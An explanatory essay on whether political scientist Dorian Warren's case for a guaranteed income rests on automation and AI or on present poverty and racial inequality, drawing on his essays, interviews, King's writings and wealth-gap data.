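# Dorian Warren on whether automation and AI justify a guaranteed income

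## Who is Dorian Warren, and what is the automation argument for a guaranteed income?

Dorian Warren is an American political scientist and organizer who campaigns for a guaranteed income, meaning regular cash payments that people don't have to work for and can spend as they choose. In 2016 he co-founded the Economic Security Project (ESP), which funds research and runs campaigns on such payments. At the time, several well-known figures in American technology and a few in the labor movement were arguing that robots and artificial intelligence (AI) would eventually make such a policy unavoidable. Warren came to the debate as a scholar of unions and race.

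Warren grew up on the South Side of Chicago, raised by his mother, a public school teacher, and his grandmother, a janitor, according to a Ford Foundation profile. After earning a doctorate in political science at Yale, he returned to Chicago as a union organizer among 7,000 hotel workers. He then taught for more than a decade at the University of Chicago and Columbia. A faculty page from his Columbia years, *Dorian T. Warren*, lists his specialties as inequality and American politics, with a focus on how marginalized groups organize. The publications on his Scholars Strategy Network profile, also titled *Dorian T. Warren*, include a study of delays in union elections and one of a program that placed young people from minority groups in New York construction careers, but nothing on robots or AI. His expertise in how workers gain and lose power gives him no special authority to forecast how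 many jobs machines will take.

In 2016 he became president of Community Change Action, the political arm of Community Change, an anti-poverty organisation that civil rights and labor leaders founded in 1968. Within two years he was running both. As of July 2026 he and Lorella Praeli were co-presidents of the two organisations, according to Community Change Action's *Leadership* page. The same page lists him as a board member of Economic Security Project (ESP) and a former fellow at the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. ESP's own *Board of Directors* page includes him among the directors but gives his title only as "co-founder", while his fellow founder Natalie Foster is listed as "board member and co-founder". The *Board of Directors* page of ESP's sister organisation, Economic Security Project Action, gives him both titles.

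Warren, Foster and Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, launched ESP as co-chairs on 8 December 2016. BIEN, the Basic Income Earth Network, reported that they promised $10 million over two years and had already committed more than $500,000 to six groups. The recipients had little in common politically, and included the Roosevelt Institute, the libertarian Niskanen Center, a group defending Alaska's yearly cash dividend to its residents, and the charity GiveDirectly, which was starting a 12-year trial with about 26,000 people in Kenya. The launch essay, Economic Security Project's *The time has come to design, develop, and organize* (2016), said ESP was not committed to any single policy and mentioned several candidates, from carbon dividends to "Social Security for all". ESP later narrowed its aims, and when Economic Security Project's *This movement — and our team — is growing* (2022)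 appeared, it had two campaigns, one to win a guaranteed income and one against corporate monopoly.

### Guaranteed income and universal basic income

The Stanford Basic Income Lab, in *What is Basic Income?*, distinguishes universal basic income (UBI) from guaranteed income, two policies that public debate tends to confuse. A UBI provides regular, unconditional cash payments to every individual in a community. A guaranteed income provides the same kind of payments, but only to some residents, typically those below a certain income. Widerquist (2024), a philosopher who has long worked on the subject, writes that advocates agree on most of the definition of a UBI but still dispute parts of it.

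In 2022 Cook County, the Illinois county that includes Chicago, opened a guaranteed income pilot to households with incomes up to 250 percent of the federal poverty level, which was $57,575 for a household of three. A couple with one child could apply if their income was $40,000 a year, but not if it was $90,000. Under a UBI, they would receive the money at either income.

The two families would not necessarily both gain money overall. Suppose a UBI gave each family $500 a month, or $6,000 a year, and the government paid for it with an extra 10 percent tax on earnings. The first family would pay $4,000 in new tax and gain $2,000 overall, while the second would pay $9,000 and lose $3,000. A payment that shrinks as earnings rise can produce much the same result, which is one reason people switch between the two terms. Warren does too. BIEN reported that at ESP's launch he spoke of "a guaranteed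 basic income for every man, woman, and child".

Most programs so far also fall short of guaranteeing an income. Under the City of Evanston's *Guaranteed Income Program 2026*, 102 families in that Illinois city get $500 a month for six months. A lottery selects them from applicants who have incomes at or below 185 percent of the poverty level and either care for a young child or are at least 55.

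The size of the payment matters as much as who gets it. *Jobs, basic income, and the future of the techno-market economy* (2017), a blog post, quotes the law professor Brishen Rogers's description of a basic income as a grant "ideally sufficient to meet basic needs". It puts one version of a UBI at $2,326 a month for an American family of five with two adults, which is roughly the poverty line. A family that has lost its wages might scrape by on that, but it could not live on $500.

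### Robots and basic income, 2015 to 2017

Brookings Institution's *How Robotics Will Affect the Availability of Employment and Social Benefits* (2015), the transcript of an October 2015 panel in Washington, opens with the moderator, Darrell West, citing an Oxford University study that found 47 percent of American workers had a high probability of seeing their jobs automated within 20 years. His two guests disagreed about what would follow. Scott Santens, a writer who campaigns for basic income, thought that technology had for decades been pushing people out of middle-skill work into fast food and cashier jobs, and that those jobs would be the easiest to automate next. Nick Hanauer, a Seattle venture capitalist, did not believe that work would run out. He said that nobody 40 years earlier would have predicted 50,000 yoga studios, and he blamed low pay on workers' loss of power. Although he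 rejected the forecast of mass job loss, Hanauer was "incredibly intrigued" by basic income.

Three months later Sam Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator and now chief executive of OpenAI, advertised for someone to run a five-year study of basic income. In *Basic Income*, Altman (2016) wrote that he was "fairly confident" some version of the policy would be introduced nationally as technology eliminated traditional jobs and created massive new wealth. By May Y Combinator had chosen Oakland, California, for a pilot, reasoning that the technology that replaced jobs should also generate the resources to pay for a basic income (Fortune, 2016). At a technology conference that spring, Altman said he expected technology to "eliminate jobs faster than we can create them" (The Next Web, 2016).

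The best-known labor leader to come around to a UBI was Andy Stern, who had led the 2.2-million-member Service Employees International Union until 2010. In his 2016 book *Raising the Floor*, as BuzzFeed summarised it, he argued that a UBI would become a necessity as automation and on-demand work spread. In an extract on a World Bank blog, he also gave a reason unrelated to automation, arguing that poverty is a lack of income, so the remedy should be income.

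MIT Technology Review attributed the renewed American interest in a guaranteed income largely to technology leaders who were promoting the idea. In a 2019 survey article reproduced by the Stanford Basic Income Lab, the Stanford philosopher Juliana Bidadanure counted inequality, insecure work and poverty as important causes of the revival, but thought that fear of automation primarily explained it. Both are judgements about why the idea became popular, and those reasons could still turn out to be wrong.

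The founders of the Economic Security Project (ESP) tried to hold this mixed group together. Those who signed its *Statement of Belief, Signed by 100+ Leaders* (2016) agreed that "automation, globalization, and financialization" (the last being the growing weight of finance in the economy) were changing the nature of work, and that nobody should live in poverty in a time of immense wealth. The signers included Altman, Stern, Black Lives Matter co-founder Alicia Garza, two policy specialists from the Niskanen Center, and Warren, who signed as a Roosevelt Institute fellow.

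Boston Review published a forum on the subject that BIEN dates to spring 2017. Its editors began with the worry that technology and the loss of manufacturing jobs would bring mass unemployment, and noted that basic income had drawn support "from Silicon Valley to labor". In its shop description of the issue, the magazine called these allies "strange bedfellows". Automation prompted the forum, but several contributors focused on other issues. Rogers wrote the lead essay, which was wary of basic income as a substitute for workers' power. The investor Roy Bahat replied with "The Silicon Valley Case", the economist Diane Coyle with "An Answer to the Wrong Question" and Warren with "Reparations and Basic Income".

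### The automation argument

Its advocates seldom set the argument out in full. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. Machines, AI included, will take over much of the work that people now do for pay.
2. Most people live on wages, either their own or those of someone in their household.
3. New jobs and retraining will not restore the lost wages, or will not do so in time.
4. So people will need an income from somewhere else, and the government should provide it as regular, unconditional cash.

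The Oxford figure of 47 percent supports the first premise less strongly than it seems to, because it covers jobs that machines could probably do, and an employer may keep a worker in such a job for years or change the job instead of cutting it. But the premise can hold without mass unemployment. In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, the economists Korinek and Juelfs (2022) consider machines that substitute for human labor and so drive down wages, making labor economically redundant only at the end of the process. A driver who competes with a cheap self-driving truck may keep a job but earn too little to live on.

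Hardly anyone disputes the second premise. Counting only wages understates it in the United States, where many people also get their health insurance, pension and disability cover through a job, as West reminded the Brookings audience.

Most of the disagreement is over the third. Hanauer argued from history that people once dug holes with their fingernails, and although one machine now does the work of thousands of them, more people dig holes for a living than ever. Santens replied that a new job is no comfort if it pays less than the old one and is next to be automated. Altman replied that the change would come too fast. These replies support different policies. If good new jobs appear ten years late, displaced workers need help for ten years. A permanent income for everyone follows only if wages stay down permanently.

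Hanauer also asked who would buy the burgers if robots flipped them all and nobody earned a wage. That is a fair question, but a supporter of basic income would say it also helps their case, because it shows that customers must get money from somewhere.

The last step of the argument rests on several assumptions. Y Combinator expects enough abundance to make a basic income affordable, but the new wealth would first belong to whoever owns the machines, so a government would have to tax it or own a share. Cash is also only one possible response. West's list at Brookings included a reformed tax credit for low earners and accounts to pay for lifelong learning, and others would add a job guarantee, a public promise of paid work for anyone who wants it. Altman expected a national scheme "at some point in the future" and asked for a study. His forecast is a good reason to prepare, but on its own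 it does little to justify starting payments this year.

### The present-need argument

The other case for a guaranteed income starts from conditions that already exist. Many people, including many who work, are poor or one bill away from financial trouble, and low pay, discrimination and gaps in public programmes keep them that way. Regular cash would relieve the hardship without doing greater harm, so the government should pay it now.

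ESP's launch essay made this case three days after the founding statement. It said typical household incomes had not moved in decades while housing, health care and education had become far more expensive, and that the post-war economy had never worked for many Black and brown Americans. The essay saw no need to "wait for the onslaught of artificial intelligence". Economic Security Project's *Guaranteed Income* page still starts from stagnant wages and the nearly half of households without $400 in cash for an emergency. Hughes made the same argument in his own proposal. BIEN's review of it, *Economic Security for All*, credits him with pointing out that experts disagree about how many jobs automation will destroy, and that the job market is unstable enough already.

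Someone who argues for a guaranteed income from present need can drop the first and third premises of the automation argument, that machines will take over much work and that new jobs will not replace the old ones. Neither is needed because the complaint is about the jobs people have now. The argument still relies on people's dependence on wages, which explains why low pay hurts them so much. The advocate also has to show that cash is a better remedy than a higher minimum wage, stronger unions or a job guarantee, since a critic can accept every figure about poverty and still prefer one of these.

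The automation argument also needs different evidence. ESP points to Stockton, California, where 125 people chosen at random received $500 a month for two years and, by its account, became more likely to find full-time work. That result helps answer whether cash helps people in today's economy and whether it makes them idle, but it provides very little evidence about an economy in which full-time work has become scarce, because jobs were available to the recipients.

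Many supporters use both arguments. Stern did, and so did Altman, who hoped that a basic income would help eliminate poverty as well as make up for lost jobs. ESP's founding statement is compatible with either argument, so a signature doesn't show which one mattered more to the signer. It would be more informative to ask whether signers would still want the payments if automation did not eliminate jobs.

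## How much of Warren's case rests on automation and AI?

Warren would want a guaranteed income even if automation and AI were not a concern. In *A Universal Basic Income +*, an essay for the Economic Security Project dated 10 October 2017, he argued that "one need not be only concerned with future trends" to think that a UBI would help Black Americans. His evidence was that Black unemployment was already twice as high as white unemployment at nearly every level of education, and that many Black people with jobs earned very little. He wrote that Black workers had faced the same two problems fifty years earlier.

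By saying "only", however, Warren allowed that future trends might be a further concern, and later in the same essay he treated them as one. It is still unclear how much they matter to him. Automation could be a necessary premise, in which case his argument fails if machines don't take much work. It could be an additional reason that strengthens his argument but isn't essential to it. Or it could be irrelevant to him, a subject that mostly his colleagues and interviewers brought up. Warren's remarks on the future of work between 2016 and 2022 are few and short enough to check each reading against them.

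### The 2016 brief and interview

In August 2016, four months before ESP launched, the Movement for Black Lives, a network of more than 50 organizations, published its first policy platform. Warren wrote the movement's policy brief on UBI, part of which the Basic Income Earth Network reproduced. He proposed an income for every adult that would cover basic needs, with an additional amount for Black Americans. The platform included the proposal under its demand for reparations, or compensation for slavery and the discrimination that followed.

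One sentence of the section is about the future. Warren expected work to "change rapidly and significantly in the decades to come". He thought Black Americans and other disadvantaged groups would probably "bear the brunt" of the resulting insecurity, "no matter how profound those changes are".

Warren didn't mention machines in that sentence or the rest of the section. His words could describe a shift from permanent jobs to temporary contracts as well as they could describe automation. He didn't predict a shortage of jobs either. He wrote of "economic insecurity and volatility", which people can suffer while employed. The sentence therefore lacks two premises of the automation argument, that machines will take over much paid work and that new jobs will not make up for it. But he did take it for granted that large changes were coming.

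Other parts of the section better explain why Warren wanted an income that didn't depend on a job. He objected to the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up the pay of low earners, because people need a job to receive it and racism keeps many Black Americans out of jobs that already exist. People who argue from automation, by contrast, want to separate income from work because they expect too little work. Warren also wanted an income floor for people coming out of prison.

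Warren's ideas for funding a UBI didn't depend on automation either. They included higher taxes on the wealthy, a carbon tax, a tax on financial transactions, dividends from commonly owned assets such as oil, and money saved on criminal justice. Y Combinator, by contrast, was counting on a windfall from new technology.

Portside's *What a Black Lives Matter Economic Agenda Looks Like* is a repost of an email interview that Warren gave Janell Ross of *The Washington Post* the same month. Warren did not mention automation in the interview. He called a guaranteed livable income one of the platform's key components, "especially given a precarious job market" and Black unemployment that had been double the white rate for over 40 years.

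Ross then asked Warren which three of the platform's proposals he would pick if the next president offered to adopt three. Warren said the decision wasn't his, but that he thought the most critical were a federal and state jobs program, the right of workers to organize, and reparations.

Guaranteed income may have been implicit in Warren's top three reforms, because the platform's UBI was part of its demand for reparations. Warren also told Ross that the three reforms would eliminate absolute poverty, the same claim he had made for a UBI in the brief.

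The jobs program reveals more about Warren's view, because someone who believed paid work was about to run out would have less reason to propose one, though a government can hire people whom no company wants. Warren expected the three reforms to bring full employment and "access to the labor market", so he seems to have thought there were plenty of jobs but that Black workers were shut out of them.

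### Why the disadvantaged would lose most

Warren returned to the subject in the 2017 essay, writing that "potential changes in the nature of work will disproportionately hurt black Americans". He was less sure than in the brief that the changes would come, but more sure about who would suffer from them. He gave this harm as one of two reasons for paying Black Americans an additional amount, the other being their accumulated disadvantages in income, wealth and inheritance. His reasons for paying everyone else did not involve the future of work.

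His claim is about who loses, and he meant it to hold whether the total loss was large or small. Warren never put it as a formula, but a simple one shows how that is possible. Suppose machines take a fraction *s* of the jobs they are able to do. In each group of workers, a share *e* hold jobs of that kind, and each person who loses one suffers an average harm *h*, measured for example in months of lost pay. The average loss per worker is then *s* × *e* × *h*. Dividing the figure for Black workers by the figure for white workers removes *s*:

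Black loss ÷ white loss = (Black *e* ÷ white *e*) × (Black *h* ÷ white *h*)

The ratio stays the same regardless of how many jobs automation eliminates. It depends on how many people in each group hold vulnerable jobs and how badly they fare after losing them.

The Joint Center, a think tank that studies policy affecting Black Americans, worked with the National Urban League on a draft brief about jobs vulnerable to automation. According to the Joint Center's *Workforce Policy*, the brief put 27 percent of African American workers in the jobs at highest risk, compared with 24 percent of white workers and 31 percent of Latino workers. If machines took a tenth of those jobs, 2.7 percent of Black workers and 2.4 percent of white workers would lose theirs. If machines took half, the figures would be 13.5 and 12 percent. The Black rate is one-eighth higher in both cases, which is a real difference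 but too small to be called "the brunt".

Most of the inequality would have to arise after the job is lost. The Joint Center lists several reasons African Americans have a harder time changing jobs, including hiring bias, less access to transport and useful social networks, and a lack of digital skills. If a Black worker who lost a job took twice as long as a white worker to find another (an invented figure), the average loss would be 2.25 times as large, and most of that gap would come from the longer search.

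This also helps the claim hold if the technology changes. The Joint Center's estimate predates the AI systems that now do office work, and if AI replaced well-paid office jobs first, a larger share of white workers than Black workers might hold vulnerable jobs. If, for example, 20 percent of Black workers and 25 percent of white workers held such jobs, and Black workers still took twice as long to find new work, they would lose on average 1.6 times as many months of pay as white workers.

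But "no matter how profound" goes too far. The ratio stays constant only if the harm per lost job does, and it might not in a very large shock. When employers are still hiring, contacts and the absence of discrimination help a white applicant find the next job. If hardly anyone were hiring, those advantages would be worth much less, and people would spend more similar lengths of time out of work. Savings would still matter, since a family that owns its house can hold out longer than one that rents and is in debt. Warren's claim is therefore most convincing for small and medium-sized shocks, and less certain for the one that technology leaders were predicting.

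Others combined the claim with a forecast of mass unemployment. Joint Center's *Economic Policy* quotes the program of a January 2019 conference panel called "Black People vs Robots", whose organizers wrote that robots were "poised to put millions of people out of work" and that Black and poor people would "undoubtedly bear the brunt". Warren made the claim about unequal harm without forecasting mass unemployment. That claim is safer because it can hold even if automation arrives slowly, but it is a weaker argument for a guaranteed income because the total job losses could be small. A government would need the forecast Warren left out to decide how large the payments should be and how soon they should start.

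Unequal exposure also doesn't favor cash over other kinds of help. Stricter enforcement of discrimination law, better public transport, or the jobs program on Warren's own list would also reduce the harm of losing a job, so he needs other reasons for preferring cash.

### Robot unions

Warren talked about robots in an April 2018 podcast interview with Adam Simpson, *Towards the Inclusive Workers’ Movement of the Future*. Simpson asked whether unions were out of date in a gig economy. Warren answered that a leading economist had announced the end of trade unions in the early 1930s, a few years before their biggest burst of growth. He was confident that workers would invent a new kind of union for the new economy too. "Hey, if we get robots, I think we're going to have robot unions," he said, because "we'll figure out a way to exploit them too."

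This is a joke about how often people have wrongly declared the labor movement dead. We can learn very little from it about how many jobs there will be, and Warren wasn't sure that the robots would arrive. If the joke has a serious point, it is that new technology doesn't end the conflict between employers and their workers, human or robot.

Guaranteed income came up only near the end of the conversation. When Simpson asked what it would mean for working families, and then for unions and racial inequality, Warren talked about abolishing absolute poverty, about human dignity, and about workers who could afford to turn down a bad job. He did not return to automation. He told Simpson that every capitalist economy produces poverty, which implies that Americans would need protection from it with or without smarter machines. He also wanted to fight for a job guarantee alongside a guaranteed income.

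The amount Warren had in mind also suggests that he did not expect millions of people's occupations to disappear for good. He used Simpson's example of $1,000 a month, or $12,000 a year, and admitted that it would not lift someone in New York City out of poverty. A full-time worker on $15 an hour earns about $31,000 a year before tax, so the payment would replace less than two-fifths of even that wage. It would greatly help someone in a low-paid job or between jobs, but a person whose occupation had disappeared for good would need much more.

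### Natalie Foster and the "future concern"

The clearest rejection of the automation argument in any interview with Warren came from Natalie Foster, his fellow co-founder of ESP. In *Guaranteed Income with Natalie Foster and Dorian Warren*, an episode of the podcast Denizen recorded late in 2021, she recalled that when the debate about basic income took off, some people wanted to base it on "a future concern" about automation and AI eliminating jobs. She said ESP had replied that this was unnecessary because "the here and now" was argument enough. She described families who could not find $400 in an emergency and workers whose hours changed from week to week.

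Foster still included automation a few sentences later in a list of shocks, with forest fires, droughts, freezes and viruses, that people would get through more easily if they could count on a check every month. This is an argument for insurance, because a steady income is valuable when disaster strikes even if nobody can predict which disaster it will be or whether machines will cause it. Warren's claim about the disadvantaged fits well with this argument because it is about the people who would need the insurance most.

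The host, Jenny Stefanotti, then invited Warren to speak, and he said he wanted to "add on to everything Natalie said" with some history. He said he had come to guaranteed income through Martin Luther King Jr. and the Black Panther Party, then discussed the welfare rights movement and women's unpaid care work. He never mentioned automation or AI. Neither Foster's remark nor Stefanotti's comment in her introduction that the job-loss rationale was "wholly unconvincing" should be attributed to him. Building on Foster's answer suggests that he had no objection to it, but he may not have agreed with every sentence. He had made a milder version of the point himself in 2017, when he wrote that people need not be concerned *only* with the future.

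Warren talked about the future towards the end of the conversation, but he did not name AI among his worries. He spoke of an "existential climate crisis", threats to American democracy and rising political violence. He also predicted that by 2030 the people who had received guaranteed income payments would have become a constituency for making them permanent.

Goodpods' listing of the episode (2022) gives its release date as 6 December 2022, less than a week after the launch of ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced much of the public to modern AI. But Foster and Warren discuss the monthly child tax credit payments of 2021 as a current program, which means they recorded the episode about a year earlier. Warren's silence on AI was therefore not a response to ChatGPT.

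### Work and worth, and the years since

The same caution applies to The Century Foundation's *Your Work Is Not Your Worth, Part 2*, a conversation between Warren, the host Rebecca Vallas and Aisha Nyandoro, who runs a guaranteed income program for Black mothers in Jackson, Mississippi. The podcast Off-Kilter released it on 21 October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT appeared.

Warren argued that Americans should stop treating a person's worth as something they earn by working. He traced this habit to slavery and to employment law that America inherited from feudal England. He said that people who benefited from others' work made up stories about why work was good for those who did it.

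An advocate of the automation argument could use this point, because if there were no longer enough jobs for everyone, a society that respected only people with jobs would treat many of its members badly. Warren didn't make that argument, although he had an obvious opening when Vallas brought up science fiction and asked him about organizing as a form of time travel. Warren's examples of people who had to imagine a different future were an enslaved person in 1851 and a working-class Black woman in Mississippi in 1960.

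From 2023 to 2026, as AI became an ordinary tool in many workplaces, Warren seems to have made no substantial public statement about what it means for guaranteed income. He may have discussed it in a speech or short article that attracted little attention. ESP's position can't be taken as his, because he is one of several people who lead the organization. His earlier remarks are compatible with two views he might hold now: he might take the prospect of mass job loss more seriously than he did in 2018, or he might see it as another distraction from poverty.

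### Premise, additional reason or irrelevant?

Warren's argument does not depend on automation. Without the sentence about changing work, the 2016 brief's case for a UBI would still rest on poverty, discrimination and the failings of existing programs. Without the equivalent clause, the 2017 essay would lose one of its two reasons for paying Black Americans an additional amount, but its case for the payment to everyone would not change.

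The best evidence that automation matters to Warren's case is that he signed ESP's founding statement, which mentions automation. But the statement also objected to poverty, which Warren had already criticized.

The idea that automation is irrelevant to him is harder to dismiss, because it would explain why he didn't mention it when he talked about guaranteed income in 2018, 2021 and 2022. But his silence is weak evidence, because his hosts asked about other things and, in 2021, Foster had covered automation just before he spoke. He may also have adapted to his listeners. In 2018 he told Simpson that the language he used to describe racial inequality "often depends on the audience", and these were progressive podcasts, where automation was unlikely to be the most persuasive argument for cash. He might have said more about technology to software investors.

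The view that automation was irrelevant to Warren's case also fails to explain his position in 2016 and 2017. The essay is only about a page long, and he would hardly have spent part of it on changes in the nature of work if he thought they made no difference. For those two years at least, automation is best understood as a minor additional reason for a guaranteed income. It supported the extra payment to Black Americans more than the payment to everyone, and it depended more on how employers and governments already treated the people who would lose their jobs than on what machines would be able to do.

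## Why does Warren start from poverty and racial inequality?

Warren came to guaranteed income through Black politics, and his sources predate the current debate about AI by about half a century. In his 2017 essay for the Economic Security Project, he cited the Black Panther Party's 1966 platform and Martin Luther King Jr.'s last book. On the Denizen podcast, he added the National Welfare Rights Organization, a movement of welfare recipients led by poor Black women. All three demands date from the late 1960s, when fewer than 4 percent of American workers were unemployed, so the idea had supporters even in a strong job market.

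### King, the Panthers and the welfare rights movement

In *Where We Are Going*, a passage from that last book, King (1967) complained that American anti-poverty programs worked indirectly, by trying to improve housing, schooling or family life first. He had become convinced that abolishing poverty directly with a guaranteed income would be simpler and more effective. Warren read that line aloud on Denizen and called himself a "poverty abolitionist".

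The Atlantic's *Free Money at the Edge of the Tech Boom* (2017) quotes the Panthers' demand that the federal government give every man "employment or a guaranteed income". Warren's version has "every person". The Panthers asked for one or the other, as did King, who called for either full employment or incomes. Warren wants both a guaranteed income and a job guarantee, and in 2017 he described the Panthers and King as demanding both.

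Warren gives the welfare mothers the most credit. In *Dr. King Dreaming*, an undated essay for Community Change, he called Johnnie Tillman and the other women of the organization the "foremothers" of the campaign and said they had won King over to it. On Denizen he said they had been making the demand since the early 1960s, in southern states that tried hard to keep Black women off welfare. New America's *A Universal Basic Income Would Set the Terms of a Progressive Agenda* describes them demanding "decent income as a right" in 1967, the year King's book came out. If they started only in 1967, they had little time to persuade King, although local groups may have raised the idea earlier.

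### What King thought about automation

King's 1967 passage contains parts of the automation argument, though it doesn't mention automation by name. King blamed unemployment on "dislocations" in the economy as well as on discrimination, and expected that someone would have to devise new kinds of work for people who could not find traditional jobs. He also thought the country had become so good at production that it would have far too many consumer goods unless people who produced nothing could afford to buy them. Nick Hanauer had the same worry about who would buy burgers made by robots.

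King was more explicit in his last Sunday sermon, days before his assassination in April 1968. *The Triple Revolution*, an encyclopedia article about a 1964 memorandum of the same name, quotes him on a technological revolution "with the impact of automation and cybernation". He was echoing the memorandum's title. Its signers had called for a guaranteed income because they expected computers to break the link between jobs and incomes. King did not draw that conclusion in the lines the article quotes. But in *A Blow to Ghettoization*, the philosopher Tommie Shelby (2017) thinks King wanted a basic income for the poor for two reasons, automation and the continuing exclusion of poor Black people in the cities from the economy.

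In *Dr. King Dreaming*, Warren quoted a 1965 warning by King's adviser Bayard Rustin that the market alone would no longer find a place for everyone who was willing to work. Warren wrote that Rustin had seen the consequences of automation and deindustrialization and knew that Black workers would suffer them first. This passage is closer to the automation argument than anything Warren said on the podcasts, but it is about 1965, and he did not extend it to AI. It also makes the same point as his 2016 brief, that disadvantaged workers suffer most when work changes.

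So Warren can't show that automation is irrelevant just by citing King, but he can say that the other half of King's case, about racial inequality, has held up better. In *Where do we go from here?*, a speech Warren first read in the 1990s, King (1967) said that Black Americans had twice the unemployment of whites and half the income. Fifty years later Warren could still write that Black unemployment was double the white rate, while the mass joblessness that the memorandum's signers expected had not arrived. Their mistake is weak evidence about what AI will do, since AI can do far more than the computers of 1964. But it's a good reason for someone who learned his politics from this movement not to base the case for a guaranteed income on a forecast.

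### Dignity, care and the trouble with work requirements

Warren argues that every human being has dignity, so nobody should have to starve or sleep on the street. Because the United States has the money to prevent this, he thinks it owes everyone an income floor. He made roughly this argument to Adam Simpson in 2018. On Denizen, he complained that Americans "attach dignity only to wage labor and work" and suggested attaching it to "our personhood" instead.

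If the country owes people the income, their claim to it doesn't depend on how many jobs there are. A driver who loses his job to a self-driving truck has the same claim as a woman employers won't hire because she is Black, or someone who has never looked for a job.

Food parcels and public housing also keep people from starving or sleeping outside, but Warren favors cash because other kinds of help often come with supervision. In the 2016 brief, which the Basic Income Earth Network reproduced, he objected to the rules on what people may buy with food stamps, which he thought rested on racist ideas about the recipients. King also believed that dignity would flourish when people had a stable income and could make their own decisions.

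Warren made what he called a feminist argument for a guaranteed income. Women do a great deal of vital unpaid work, looking after children, elderly relatives and people with disabilities, and he thinks the country undervalues it because women do it. A guaranteed income would pay them something for it. This is a partial reply to an objection many people would raise, that anyone who can work owes something in return for the income.

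This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that people without jobs contribute nothing. But an equal income is a poorly targeted way to pay for care, because a mother looking after two small children would get the same $1,000 a month as a single man with no one to look after. In *Universal Basic Income and Divergent Theories of Gender Justice*, Lenczewska finds that feminist theorists disagree about whether a basic income would help women at all, and that both sides rely on unstated assumptions. The money might allow a woman to leave a bad husband or a bad job, but it might also persuade a couple that she should stay at home because she earns less.

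Shelby rejects the demand for work more radically than Warren does. He argues that many poor Black Americans have good reason to refuse the jobs on offer, because racism shaped both the jobs and the rules that push people into them. Many who do comply with those rules remain poor. Warren objects that work requirements punish people whom employers won't hire. His objection is easier to accept because it applies even to someone who would take any job. Under a tax credit for low earners, someone who can't get hired receives neither a wage nor the credit.

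Warren has sometimes accepted less than unconditional cash. In *Dr. King Dreaming* he backed campaigns to expand state child tax credits and Earned Income Tax Credits "as a form of guaranteed income". The Earned Income Tax Credit pays nothing to people without earnings, and in 2016 he had criticized benefits of this kind for depending on work. He seems to have accepted it as something states might pass once Congress had let the larger federal child credit expire.

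### The Universal PLUS Basic Income

Warren relies on history to justify paying some people more than others, because dignity belongs to everyone equally and can't justify a difference. He told Simpson that Black Americans had lived through 25 decades of slavery and ten of Jim Crow segregation, and that only five had passed since the civil rights laws. In the 2017 essay he added that they had helped build the country's infrastructure, banks and legal system but had not received their share of the wealth.

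Warren proposes a basic income for every adult, with a reparations supplement for Black Americans, and calls it the Universal PLUS Basic Income (U+BI). In 2018 he suggested $1,000 a month for everyone and "maybe" a total of $1,200 for Black Americans. The supplement would last for a set period, but he did not say how long.

The taxes and dividends he listed in 2016 would fund the general payment. He suggested funding the supplement for Black Americans by earmarking governments' savings from spending less on criminal justice. About one in eight American adults is Black, so a 20 percent supplement for them would raise the cost of the whole program by only about 2.5 percent.

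Warren calls this approach targeted universalism. According to the Center for High Impact Philanthropy's *Guaranteed Income Primer for Funders* (2022), programs for everyone, such as Social Security, tend to win lasting political support but often leave differences between groups unchanged, while programs for particular groups leave many people out. Warren's general payment is meant to reach everyone, and the supplement is meant to reduce the differences between groups.

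Even without the supplement, he argued, an equal payment could help Black Americans more, because they earn less on average. A payment of $12,000 a year would raise a $30,000 income by 40 percent and a $60,000 income by 20 percent. The lower income would rise from 50 to 58 percent of the higher one, but the gap would still be $30,000. If the poorer person were Black and also received the supplement, the gap would shrink to $27,600. Taxes could narrow it further, and Warren wanted them to fall mainly on the wealthy.

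King might have found Warren's $12,000 too low, since Warren said it was about the official poverty line for one person. King wanted the guarantee to be pegged to the median income and to rise with the nation's income, because he thought that one set at the lowest levels would "simply perpetuate welfare standards".

### The racial wealth gap

Recent figures support Warren's premise that the hardship already exists. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) reports that median family income rose 7 percent after inflation between the two surveys, but that Black families' median income fell. The Federal Reserve's *Overall Financial Well-Being* reports that 60 percent of Black adults were at least doing okay financially in 2025, compared with 79 percent of white adults.

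The difference in wealth, meaning what a household owns minus what it owes, is much larger. DeSilver (2026), in *The Median Wealth of Black U.S. Households Has Fallen by a Quarter*, puts the 2025 median at $332,100 for white households and $36,800 for Black households, a difference of $295,300.

If a Black household with one adult saved the whole supplement of $2,400 a year and earned no return on it, and white wealth did not change, closing the wealth gap would take 123 years. A couple with two supplements would need about 62 years.

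Those assumptions are generous. If both households' wealth grew by just 0.8 percent a year, the gap would widen by about $2,400 annually, cancelling out a single supplement. With faster growth, the gap would widen despite the supplement, because the same percentage adds far more dollars to the larger amount. Between 2022 and 2025, the gap widened by almost $11,000 a year.

The supplement could still matter a great deal to a family that managed to save it. At $200 a month, it would total $24,000 over ten years, nearly two-thirds of what the median Black household owns now. *Exploring Guaranteed Income Through a Racial and Gender Justice Lens* (Bhattacharya, 2019) compared monthly payments, a yearly lump sum and Warren's model, and concluded that only Warren's would let communities of color build wealth. They would build it slowly, though, and a family that needed the money for rent would not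 build any.

Warren told Simpson that a guaranteed income would go "a huge way" towards addressing the wealth gap, but then said that by itself it would do nothing about "the structures of racial capitalism", by which he meant an economy that has long profited from racial inequality. The arithmetic supports the second statement. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò supports U+BI but worries that a basic income could do harm if it replaced other protections. In *Universal Basic Income, Racial Justice, Climate Justice*, he argues that cash alone can't solve problems such as insecure housing or danger at home.

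### Would the supplement cost too much support?

Warren began his 2017 essay by admitting that UBI and reparations were two of the most unpopular ideas in American politics. Combining them could lose voters who would have accepted a UBI on its own. King had avoided that risk. He wrote that his plan was not a "civil rights" program, pointed out that two-thirds of the poor were white, and hoped that Black and white Americans would fight for it together.

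Survey research partly supports both men. In The Independent's *Ahead of his time, Martin Luther King Jr. was an early proponent*, the political scientists Tarah Williams and Andrew Bloeser report that most white Americans favored a UBI in two of three surveys. White respondents who scored high on racial resentment, a standard measure of anti-Black prejudice, were more likely to oppose it, especially if they had high incomes. But resentful whites with low incomes tended to support it, apparently because they would gain from it.

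That last group matters most to Warren's plan, since he wants poor white and Black Americans on the same side. They would still get $12,000 under U+BI. But the surveys were about a UBI that didn't pay Black Americans more, and people who resent Black Americans could well react differently to one that openly favors them.

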